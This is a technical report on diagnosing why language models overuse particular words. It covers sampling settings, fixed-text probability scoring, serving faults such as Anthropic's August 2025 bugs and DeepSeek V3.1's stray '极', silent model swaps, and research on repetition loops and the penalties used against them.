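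The most useful single condition is a temperature of 1 with no truncation and no penalties. The sampler then draws each token with the probability the model assigns it, so if a word is still overused, temperature, truncation and penalties cannot be the cause. The cause may still be the prompt, or faulty sampling code that ignores the settings.

Sampling this way can pick an unsuitable token, which can derail the rest of the response. If such tokens hold just 0.1% of the probability at each step, a 500-token response has a 39% chance of containing at least one. The investigator should read a sample of the responses and report how many have broken down. A second run with top-p at 0.99 is also sensible, since it removes much of the tail and raises any surviving token's probability by at most 1% at each position.

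### Fixed-text scoring

*Fixed-text scoring* avoids sampling. The investigator supplies a text and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.

An investigator can compare alternative words in the same position by reading their probabilities directly, such as those of "tapestry", "mixture" and "blend" after "The city is a rich". This is especially helpful for rare words, because estimating a probability of 0.1% takes thousands of samples, while a single pass through the model gives it exactly.

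A more thorough version goes through whole texts and adds up the word's probability at every position where it could start:

expected uses = Σ p(word | text before position i)

The sum has to include positions where the writer chose a different word. If the investigator scores only sentences that contain "tapestry", the result will mostly show that those sentences suit the word. Human writing in the relevant genre is a good source of texts because its contexts don't depend on any decoding setting, but the model might never have produced those contexts itself.

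Scoring the model's own responses checks directly whether decoding is adding a word. Suppose "tapestry" occurs 40 times in 1,000 responses. If the model's unadjusted probabilities for the word, summed over every position in those responses, come to 38, decoding has added almost nothing at the points where the word could appear. If they come to 12, about 28 uses are unexplained. Under plain sampling at T = 1, the count would vary around 12 with a standard deviation of at most √12, or 3.5, so the surplus is far too large to be chance. The settings or the software must be raising the word's probability after the model computes it.

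This check misses indirect effects. If a low temperature leads the model to set most of the stories in castles, where tapestries are likely anyway, the expected count rises along with the actual one. An untruncated run at T = 1 would reveal this because fewer stories would be set in castles, so the two checks work best together.

The text has to include the same system prompt and chat template as the original request. The investigator also needs to know whether the software reports probabilities before or after adjusting them for temperature and penalties. Scoring the same text at two temperatures shows whether they have been adjusted for temperature, because unadjusted values don't change.

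### How much vocabulary survives a change of sampling

The formulas allow decoding to have large effects, but they don't show how large these are in practice. One way to find out is to test whether a classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, can tell sampling settings apart as easily as it can tell models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of several models. They trained a classifier to identify the source model using 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on the rest. They then used the same type of classifier on responses from Llama 3.1 8B alone, to predict which sampling method (greedy decoding, plain temperature sampling, top-k or top-p) had produced each one.

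| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four open models wrote the response | 96.3% | 25% |
| Which of two sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote it | 63.1% to 85.5% | 50% |
| Which of two sampling methods produced it | 50.0% to 59.6% | 50% |
| Which of five temperatures, from 0 to 1, produced it | 37.9% | 20% |

Greedy decoding and temperature sampling were the easiest pair of sampling methods to tell apart, but they were still harder to tell apart than the most similar pair of Qwen models. Accuracy across five temperatures was 37.9%, nearly twice the chance level, so Sun and colleagues seem too dismissive in calling it only marginally better than chance. Temperature clearly leaves some trace, but it is faint compared with the differences between models.

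Much of the difference between the models is in their vocabulary. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting from each response and shuffled its words, the classifier still identified which of the four open models had written it 88.9% of the time. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 83.7% of the time. Among commercial models, this simpler classifier relied on phrases such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

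The four open models used greedy decoding, which can exaggerate small preferences, so that comparison might overstate how different their vocabularies are. But greedy decoding can't fully explain the differences, because the classifier also reached 97.1% accuracy on five commercial chat models at their default settings, where chance is 20%. Those defaults may differ, but the tests on Llama suggest that this would add little to the classifier's accuracy.

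Sun and colleagues also tested whether prompts could hide the differences. Classifier accuracy on the four open models fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they added an instruction to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% with an instruction to avoid lists, bold type and other formatting. Classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts and tested on another scored between 88.3% and 99.1%. The models' habits evidently don't depend on one set of requests or on the answers' layout. These instructions are mild, though, and a persona that dictates vocabulary would be a much harder test.

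The sampling experiment covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and includes no penalties. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on several models at one temperature and test it at another, which would directly test whether a model's vocabulary persists when the temperature changes. Because a classifier combines thousands of clues, one word could also double in frequency with almost no effect on accuracy.

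In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested broader features of style. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with top-p and the length limit held fixed. They then used a simple classifier to separate the outputs from human writing based on 14 measurements, such as sentence length and the share of long words. Its accuracy was 82.2% at temperature 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0, against a chance level of 50%. The measurements also ranked similarly in importance at each temperature, with an average correlation of 0.89.

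The most important measurement at all three temperatures was lexical diversity, the number of different words in a text divided by its total word count. In Shan and colleagues' main collection, which covers eight models, the models' texts scored higher on it than the human ones. Lexical diversity measures repetition within a text, not across texts, so a model can score high and still overuse particular words across its texts, for example by naming every heroine Elara. The study therefore supports a stable overall style across temperatures, but doesn't show that the use of any particular word is stable.

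Temperature does change a good deal of the wording. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sampled five responses to each prompt at three temperatures and measured the vocabulary diversity of pairs of responses:

vocabulary diversity = 1 − (words in both responses / words in either response)

For GPT-4o on creative writing prompts, the average was 0.51 at temperature 0, 0.75 at 1 and 0.79 at 2. If two responses each contain 200 distinct words, they would share about 132, 80 and 69 of them, respectively. Most of the change occurs between temperatures 0 and 1, and even at 2 the responses share about a third of their words. Many of the shared words must be ordinary ones like "the" and "and".

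The ideas changed much less than the words. Jain and colleagues had three language models judge whether responses differed in creative elements such as plot, tone or genre. Out of five GPT-4o responses, an average of 1.18 were distinct at temperature 0, 1.40 at 1 and 1.89 at 2. At temperature 1, asking the model for a new response with different creative elements raised the average to 3.31. When asked for a metaphor involving time, models sampled in the ordinary way tended to compare time to a river. A habit like that will bring back "river" and "current" at any reasonable temperature, even if the sentences around them change.

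Jain and colleagues kept top-p at 0.9 throughout, so their samples at temperature 1 don't quite follow the model's own probabilities. At temperature 2, the same threshold cuts off much of the tail that the higher temperature would otherwise add, which may be one reason the last increase in temperature made so little difference.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that decoding alone causes a model to overuse a word at ordinary settings. They don't show how much decoding contributes to a particular word's excess, which can only be measured by sweeping the settings for that word. They also provide very little evidence about penalties.

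### When a service hides its settings

Commercial services limit these checks. Some restrict the temperature range. Jain and colleagues could set it as high as 2 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but only as high as 1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Others fix the temperature, and many don't return probabilities.

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. GPT-4o's vocabulary diversity at temperature 0 was 0.51, and it would have been zero if the model were fully deterministic. Variation between responses therefore doesn't prove that the service is using a higher temperature.

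Services that return token probabilities often do so only for the few most likely tokens. A token missing from the list can be no more probable than the last one on it, so that last probability is an upper limit for the missing token at that position.

If the service returns no probabilities but lets users set the temperature, an investigator can estimate the probabilities by asking for a single word many times in a fixed context. Suppose that at T = 1 one word appears in 75 responses and another in 25. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so this 3 to 1 ratio should become 9 to 1 at T = 0.5. A clear departure from that in a large enough sample suggests that the service ignores or overrides the setting, or also applies truncation or penalties.

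Even when the temperature is fixed and unknown, an investigator can still infer which of two words the model favors. Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p all preserve the ranking of tokens by probability at a given position. If 1,000 requests for the missing word produce "gleamed" 460 times and "glowed" 360 times, the gap is about 3.5 standard deviations. The investigator can conclude, without knowing any of those settings, that the model itself gives "gleamed" the higher probability in that context, but not how much higher.

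This inference fails if a penalty applies, if either word takes more than one token, or if the context varies between requests. The context often varies with models that write hidden reasoning before they answer, because each response follows different reasoning. A model may also produce a different word when asked to fill a gap than when it reaches the same phrase in its own prose.

If a model's weights are downloadable, an investigator can run it on their own machine at a temperature of 1, without truncation or penalties, and compare how often the word appears there and on the commercial service. If the word is overused only on the service, the cause is the service's settings, hidden prompt or software.

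An investigator who can't see or change a closed model's sampling settings can still vary the requests and the length of the answers, and check whether the word is already overused in opening sentences. These tests can show that the deployed system overuses the word, but not how much of the excess comes from the weights and how much from the decoding settings, so a report on the word should leave that question open.

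## Faults in the software that serves the model

A model with sound weights and sensible settings can still produce strange words if the serving software has a fault. The software may compute the probabilities wrongly, drop a token from the candidates before sampling, or send a request to a server configured for a different purpose. All three happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's report gives the dates, the causes and, for some, the share of traffic affected.

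### Three faults in Claude's servers

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Characters from the wrong language | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not given |
| The same | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Miscompiled top-k step | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August, reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not given |

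On 5 August, some requests for Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers, and the worst hour came on 31 August.

Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the message before them. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server during this period. Some of them got a run of bad answers while other users noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

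The share of affected requests limits how much of a word's excess a fault can explain. If the fault affects a share a of requests, and the word's incidence is b in normal responses and h in affected ones, then

observed incidence = (1 − a) × b + a × h

If the fault affects 0.8% of responses, it can raise the share containing the word by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected response contains it. That is too little to explain a rise from 1% to 4%. A fault affecting 16% of responses could explain that rise if about a fifth of the affected responses contained the word.

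The stray Thai and Chinese characters came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It could put "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of an English answer, or cause obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test would catch the Thai greeting but not a misplaced English word, which the same kind of fault could presumably also produce.

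The history of the miscompiled top-k step goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The software computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, switched some operations to 32 bits for speed. In the 16-bit format, numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.4003 and 0.4000 both become 0.4004. Operations at different precision can therefore rank different tokens first, and the software can then drop the top token. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround.

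In late August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that they believed fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround. The workaround had been masking a separate compiler bug in *approximate top-k*, a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine should make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. The bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

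Losing the top token can help a rare word considerably. Take the earlier example in which a model gives "said" a probability of 0.90 and "intoned" 0.02. If the software drops "said" and rescales the rest, "intoned" rises tenfold to 0.20. If this happens in a share f of draws, and the top token normally has probability p₁, the average probability of another token is

p × (1 + f × p₁ / (1 − p₁))

For "intoned", that is an increase of 9% if the fault affects one draw in 100 and 90% if it affects one in ten. The relative increase is largest where the model is nearly certain of its first choice. The size of the real effect is unknown because Anthropic doesn't report how often the routine failed. Anthropic also doesn't name any ordinary English word that became more common, so these faults show how a word tic could arise but aren't a confirmed example of one.

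Anthropic had trouble establishing which models the top-k bug had affected. *Model output quality* (2025), its running notice on the incident, listed both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 on 9 September as affected by a fault whose dates match this bug's. In its full report eight days later, Anthropic confirmed only Haiku 3.5. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and had reversed the change there as a precaution.

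### Why detection was slow

The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A stray token in a calculation may not change the final answer, so a score based on final answers can stay the same while the wording gets worse.

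Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

Small spot checks had little chance of finding the misrouting in its early weeks. When it affected 0.8% of requests, there was a two-in-three chance that 50 independent requests would all go to the right servers. A 95% chance of catching at least one misrouted request required 373 requests, whereas 18 were enough during the worst hour. The requests also had to come from separate conversations, because consecutive messages usually went to the same server.

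In a comment reproduced in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software developer Mike Hearn criticized the apparent absence of unit tests, which compare the result of one piece of code with a known answer. That seems fair for the top-k routine, because its correct result is easy to compute and Anthropic's test case gave correct results on ordinary processors. But whether the bug appeared depended on the surrounding operations and even on whether debugging tools were in use, so a test of the routine alone might have passed. A unit test of the sampling code also wouldn't have detected the misrouted requests.

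### The stray "极" in DeepSeek V3.1

In August 2025, users of V3.1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, began finding the character "极" ("extreme") in unrelated text. Efficient Ops' *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character “极”* reports that the character stopped programs from compiling and corrupted structured data. In the forum post *Deepseek3.1 bugs* (2025), a user of the coding tool Cursor reports finding it in file paths. The same character appeared repeatedly, which makes this case much closer to a word tic than the Thai greeting in Claude's answers.

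The cause is disputed. Efficient Ops gives two hypotheses, contaminated training data and a learned shortcut, both of which would place the fault in the weights. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token* cites the AI researcher Huang Zhewei, who compares the problem to similar behaviour in an earlier model, R1-0528. If he is right, a training cause is more likely, although the two models could also share serving code.

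Some users instead pointed to adjacent token numbers. A token's number is its position in the vocabulary, so software that reads one position too far would print the next token. But this error should affect many different tokens, and the reports concern a single character in its simplified and traditional forms.

The evidence from different hosts is thin. Efficient Ops reports that "极" also appeared in DeepSeek's own Playground, though less often than on other companies' platforms. This is hard to reconcile with BestHub's statement that people who use V3.1 directly don't need a workaround that adds text to the prompt. Both accounts rely on user reports, without counts or matched prompts. Different settings or different kinds of work on each platform could explain why the character was rarer in the Playground.

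DeepSeek released an updated model, V3.1-Terminus, in September. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1-Terminus model with improved stability* (2025), the update reduced mixed Chinese and English output and rare character errors. The Cursor user says it fixed the "极" problem. These reports make a fault in the old weights somewhat more likely, but DeepSeek could have changed its serving software at the same time, and TechNode gives no cause for the errors.

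### When the name stays the same

Investigators can also mistake a change of model for a serving fault. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch without changing its name. Xiaomi had already updated its mimo-v2-flash model this way twice, in January and February 2026, telling customers that the name and the way of calling the model would stay the same. Xiaomi reports that in the model's reasoning mode, the success rate for tool calls (requests by the model to run an outside program) rose from 44% in the original version to 64% after the first update and 97% after the second.

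The February update also shortened the average response on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 30%, from 26,984 tokens to 18,879. A reduction that large would lower the share of responses containing a rare word by nearly 30%, even if the word's rate per token stayed the same. The token counts presumably include the model's reasoning, so the effect on final answers may be smaller.

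Sometimes a different model answers a request from the one the customer named. When Xiaomi retires a model, it first serves requests for the old name with a newer model, then later returns an error. ITHome's *小米 MiMo-V2.5-Pro 模型今日下线，替换为 V2.6-Pro 后将支持多模态理解* (2026) describes one such changeover, in which customers who requested mimo-v2.5-pro from 14 to 21 October 2026 got mimo-v2.6-pro.

The newer model fixes temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 in reasoning mode, whatever the customer requests. An investigator who ran a temperature sweep on "mimo-v2.5-pro" that week would therefore have found almost the same word counts at every setting. They might have concluded that temperature doesn't affect how often the word appears, even though the temperature never changed.

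### Configuration files, templates and rounding

Downloading the weights removes the uncertainty about names, but the weights also need the right supporting files. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*, the documentation page for an open model, warns that Xiaomi has changed two configuration files since the first release and that the old ones may degrade the model. One of the files configures the tokenizer, and in many models such a file also contains the chat template. Two hosts with identical weights could therefore send the model different tokens for the same conversation.

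Software can also add a marker twice, for example if the template inserts a start-of-text marker and the tokenizer then adds another. The readable text may look the same with or without the duplicate, so an investigator can check by printing the exact token IDs that enter the model and comparing them with the developer's reference example.

Many hosts also use *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding slightly changes the tokens' scores. If it raises a word's score by 0.1 relative to a rival's, the odds between them rise by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 11%. A tenfold increase at a single position would need a shift of 2.3. But when two tokens have close scores, even a small shift can change which one greedy decoding picks, and so change the text that follows. Only a direct comparison of the quantized and unquantized models can show how much quantization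 affects a given word.

### Finding where the fault lies

When a model's weights are open, the most direct check is to run the developer's reference code without quantization and apply fixed-text scoring to a host's responses, with the host's full prompt as context. If "极" appears far more often than the reference probabilities predict, something on the host is adding it.

With top-p truncation at 0.95, correctly working software can't choose a token from the last few per cent of the distribution. If the host prints a stray character that the reference code places far down that tail at the same position, the host's software, settings or prompt must differ from the reference.

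Even a closed model may be available from several hosts. During the worst hour on 31 August 2025, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but the share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The wrong characters and the top-k bug didn't affect outside platforms. Sending the same prompts with matched settings to the Claude API and Bedrock could therefore have shown that the stray Thai didn't come from the model's weights.

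Investigators can narrow the search further by plotting the word's daily frequency and comparing the start of the rise with the dates of known deployments. The start matters more than the peak. For example, complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August, but the routing error dated from 5 August. Dates alone can't separate changes made a day apart, like those of 25 and 26 August. Reversing one change and counting the word again gives stronger evidence, especially if the word returns when engineers restore the change.

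To check for serving faults, the record of each response needs the model identifier, exact time, host, request number and versions of any downloaded files. A label such as "Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025" is too broad because it would cover both normal and faulty servers.

If a word is equally common on several independent hosts, the weights are the most likely cause. But hosts that seem independent may run the same open-source serving program, copy the same outdated configuration file or default settings, or pass requests on to the developer's own service.

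Suppose a word that comes from the weights would appear on a second host 95% of the time, and a serving fault would recur on a truly independent host 1% of the time. Finding the word on the second host then favours the weights by 95 to 1. If the second host has a 30% chance of sharing the faulty component, the 1% becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 31%, and the ratio falls to roughly 3 to 1. Testing on one host with different chips and a different serving program therefore gives stronger evidence than testing on five that run the same program as the first.

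## Repetition loops

A model can repeat a word many times even when the sampling settings are ordinary and the servers work properly. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to list the 88 official constellations. In one response, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". The model had got stuck in a repetition loop, which someone counting words could mistake for a strong preference for "Volans".

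### How repetition reinforces itself

Suppose a model writes the same sentence twice. The context includes the model's own output, so it now contains both copies. If the model starts the sentence a third time, it can copy the rest, which language models learn to do very well. Each further copy makes the pattern clearer and the next copy more likely, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement.

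Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the effect in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, plus some hand-written dialogue, list items and code, up to 200 times each, and used fixed-text scoring to get the probability of every token in each copy. After a single repetition, the median token in the next copy had a probability above 95% in all eleven models. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds of continuing ranged from 6 to 18, depending on the model. The chance of any other token is about one in 400 at log-odds of 6 and one in 66 million at 18.

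The loop continues only if every token matches the previous copy, so the chance of m more copies is a product:

P(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Each Q is the product of the token probabilities in one copy. For a ten-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.8, Q is 11%, and the loop will probably end at once. At 0.99 per token, Q is 90%. At 0.999, Q is 99%, and the loop has a 61% chance of lasting another 50 copies.

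Truncation can make a repetition loop impossible to escape. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only one token if that token has a probability of 0.9 or more. This hardly matters in an ordinary sentence, but in a loop it makes a likely continuation certain. If each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.92, plain sampling completes another copy 43% of the time, whereas top-p completes it every time. Chen and Wang call this a lock. Under top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, while none did under plain sampling.

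Loops can also last a long time without locking. Chen and Wang collected 360 pieces of structured text, such as tables and JSON (a common data format), from each of two models. At its developers' recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the 3,000-token limit in 59 of them. Without truncation, it did so in 53 at the same temperature and in 24 at a temperature of 1. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 54, 40 and 0. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 is the most useful single test of the sampling settings, but it can still produce loops that distort a word count.

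Attention heads, the parts of a model that look back at earlier text, seem to play a role in repetition loops. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some of them lock onto a narrow stretch of recent text during a loop. Some serving software can make this worse because it saves memory by discarding stored information about earlier text that receives little attention. In a loop, this means keeping the repeated text and dropping the rest. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that detects a loop and deletes the repeated stretch from the model's stored context. On prompts designed to cause loops, the program cut the share of looping responses by more than 90 percentage points without changing the weights. This is good evidence that the repeated text itself keeps the loop going.

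### Kinds of loop and how to detect them

In a verbatim loop, the model repeats exactly the same tokens, often until it reaches the length limit. In a loose loop, part of the text changes while the rest stays the same. The Volans list is a loose loop because the numbering continued correctly from 48 to 88.

A model can also get stuck repeatedly correcting itself, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. When they allowed the larger Gemma 4 models 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the models sometimes used thousands on a single fact they couldn't recall, such as the title of one episode of *The Wire*. One response includes "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". Each attempt may be worded differently, so a search for exact repeats can miss the problem. But words such as "wait", "no" and "actually" accumulate with every restart, and anyone who counts words in such reasoning together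 with those in final answers could easily mistake them for a tic.

Researchers use very different tests for loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *VIDEOSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe videos. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies long outputs, including stories of 16,000 tokens.

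| Study | What counts as a loop |
|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | Some 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times |
| Chen and Wang | A span of at least 4 tokens appears at least 5 times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens |
| Lazaridis and colleagues, verbatim | The response ends with at least 3 copies of the same 5 to 40 tokens |
| Lazaridis and colleagues, loose | At least 4 consecutive lines match once numbering, capitals and spacing are ignored |
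| Xu and colleagues | The text has few distinct tokens, compresses unusually well and nearly reaches the length limit |
| Roush and colleagues | From some point on, at least 80% of 1,000-token windows consist at least half of repeated 32-token sequences |
| Cao and colleagues | Some 5-token sequence appears more than once |

Cao and colleagues report repetition in up to 91% of a model's video descriptions, but an ordinary description can easily use the same five tokens twice, so that figure is weak evidence of how often the models were stuck in loops. Their test is useful for comparing models but much too loose for removing loops from a word count.

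Pipis and colleagues used a strict test for looping, which flagged 4% of one large model's responses. When they relaxed it to require only a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times, it flagged 49%. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a mathematical expression that the model had good reason to reuse. However, the strict test would miss the Volans list, because the changing numbers prevent any 30-token sequence from recurring.

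Lazaridis and colleagues compared their detector with human judgments of 81 outputs. About 88% of the outputs it flagged were loops, and it found about 82% of the loops that people identified. In a separate experiment on 400 responses from Qwen3.5-4B, the Lazaridis detector flagged 74, while another research group's detector flagged 181. An investigator should therefore state which detector was used and read a sample of both the outputs it flags and those it passes.

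### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty.

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and OpenThinker3-1.5B, a distilled student that learned to reason by imitating QwQ-32B's written reasoning. The student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in only 4%.

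The 20 responses to each problem at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so the comparison has closer to 60 independent cases per model than 1,200. Even with 60, a gap of 26 percentage points is about four standard errors. Both models used greedy decoding, so the decoding rule can't explain the difference. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. The student is also much smaller, which may be why it learned imperfectly.

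The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest and 13% of those to the easiest. Two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, repeating phrases such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

To find out how learning errors could cause loops, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial task. Each model sees a map with a start point, a hub and five paths leading out from the hub, and has to reach the end of a particular path. The training examples are walks that sometimes return to the start, as a person might when solving a problem. The experiments support two mechanisms by which learning errors could cause loops.

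Pipis and colleagues call one of them risk aversion. At each step, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the correct path at the hub is hard. A model that can't tell the five paths apart spreads the 0.7 over all of them and gives each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is now the most likely single step, so greedy decoding keeps going back. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the model can't distinguish n possible hard steps, each hard step gets

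(1 − p) / n

Under greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, below the 20% it would get by picking a path at random. In a variant whose training walks also explored wrong paths, raising the temperature to 1 greatly reduced the looping, which hid the learning error without correcting it. The model's walks still averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

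The other mechanism is a small error that persists. Here the training walks choose among the five paths with equal probability, so nothing is hard to learn. The model still slightly favours one or two paths, and these tend to be the same ones each time it returns to the hub. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Under greedy decoding it visited its most-used path almost 12 times per walk on average and succeeded 44% of the time. At higher temperatures those figures were about 2 visits and 99%. This resembles a word tic because a slight bias in the weights has little effect under ordinary sampling but dominates under greedy decoding.

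The researchers also showed how training could produce self-reinforcement. When one in 1,000 training walks consisted only of a loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it started looping, its probability of repeating the loop rose towards 1.

The published version of the study corrects a mistake in how the small models handled padding, the filler tokens that make training examples equal in length. The researchers retrained the affected models, and the figures here come from the corrected version. The link to real reasoning models is less certain. In one traced response, the student got stuck repeating that a word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. When the researchers gave the text up to that point to the student and the teacher, the student looped again in all five of its continuations and the teacher in none of its five. This fits risk aversion, but one response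 can't show how common the mechanism is.

### Training data, weights and single neurons

Researchers disagree about whether loops come mainly from repetitive training text or from something else about the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes a 2023 experiment by Huayang Li's team that supports the first view. The team trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and the models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. Reducing the models' attention to repeated words during training made their output less repetitive.

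Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took its most likely next token, giving it only the last two tokens as context each time. He recorded how often the model reached a token it would repeat forever. Pythia-160M did so from 43% of the starts and GPT-Neo-125M from only 5%, although the two are similar in size and were trained on the same dataset, The Pile. The difference persisted in larger versions of both models.

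He found that the line break was the most common end point for all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models. Pythia stayed there, but GPT-Neo almost always moved on to something else. This is his most useful result for word tics because it shows that a model can tend strongly toward a token without getting stuck on it.

The study is narrow, as Vera Zúñiga states. The models received no prompt, and a prefix of only nine tokens can change the result. Models trained on the same text also differ in their tokenizers and training schedules, among other things. The comparison makes it unlikely that training text and model size alone determine this behaviour, but it doesn't identify the other causes, and it can't refute the findings of an experiment that changed the training data directly.

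Lazaridis and colleagues changed the weights of Gemma 4 E2B directly by reversing the sign of a single neuron's output. Loops fell from 13 to 0 in 128 responses, but they had chosen the neuron using those same prompts and random seeds. On 96 new responses, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit prevented five loops and caused three others. Somewhat larger edits to four Gemma 4 models reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new responses. All of those loops occurred on reworded versions of prompts the researchers had already used, and in the 26-billion-parameter model the edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

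There is therefore little evidence that one neuron causes loops in general. The experiments do show that changing a model's weights can change how often it loops at the same sampling settings. Further training can also change this rate. When Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer a different token where a loop would start, the number of looping responses to 400 prompts fell from 181 to 0, as measured by the more sensitive detector. Of the 181 responses that had looped, 113 still ran to the length limit without finishing, though they no longer looped.

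Repetition loops therefore depend on both training and decoding. Training can make a model more likely to start repeating and to continue, while decoding affects whether it escapes the loop. Even if a word's overuse disappears at a higher temperature, training may have contributed to it. For a suspected word tic, it is more useful to ask whether training favoured that word or made the model prone to loops that happened to include it.

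Training can sometimes make a model both overuse a phrase in normal descriptions and get stuck repeating it. Cao and colleagues found that their video models often repeated phrases such as "continues to", which are also common in the captions used to train some of those models. A model might well learn to do both with "continues to". The word count would then include both effects, and the investigator would need to measure them separately.

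### Penalties that suppress loops

A penalty that stops one kind of loop may not stop another. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains financial software. Loops raised its processing time from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes. The model repeated business rules, function names and the closing lines of diagrams. A presence penalty of 1.2 stopped the loops in business rules but not the other two kinds. Preference training reduced all three.

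Chen and Wang's analysis suggests that a presence penalty can fail to break a loop because it stays the same size however long the loop lasts, while a frequency penalty grows with each repetition. If a token has log-odds of 6 and the penalty affects none of its rivals, a presence penalty of 1.2 reduces its probability only from 99.75% to 99.2%. A frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 10 from the log-odds after 20 uses, which reduces the probability to 1.8%. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the repeated texts locked under top-p. A frequency penalty that counted the full context left none locked. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, a common default, it left 56% to 99% locked in those ten models.

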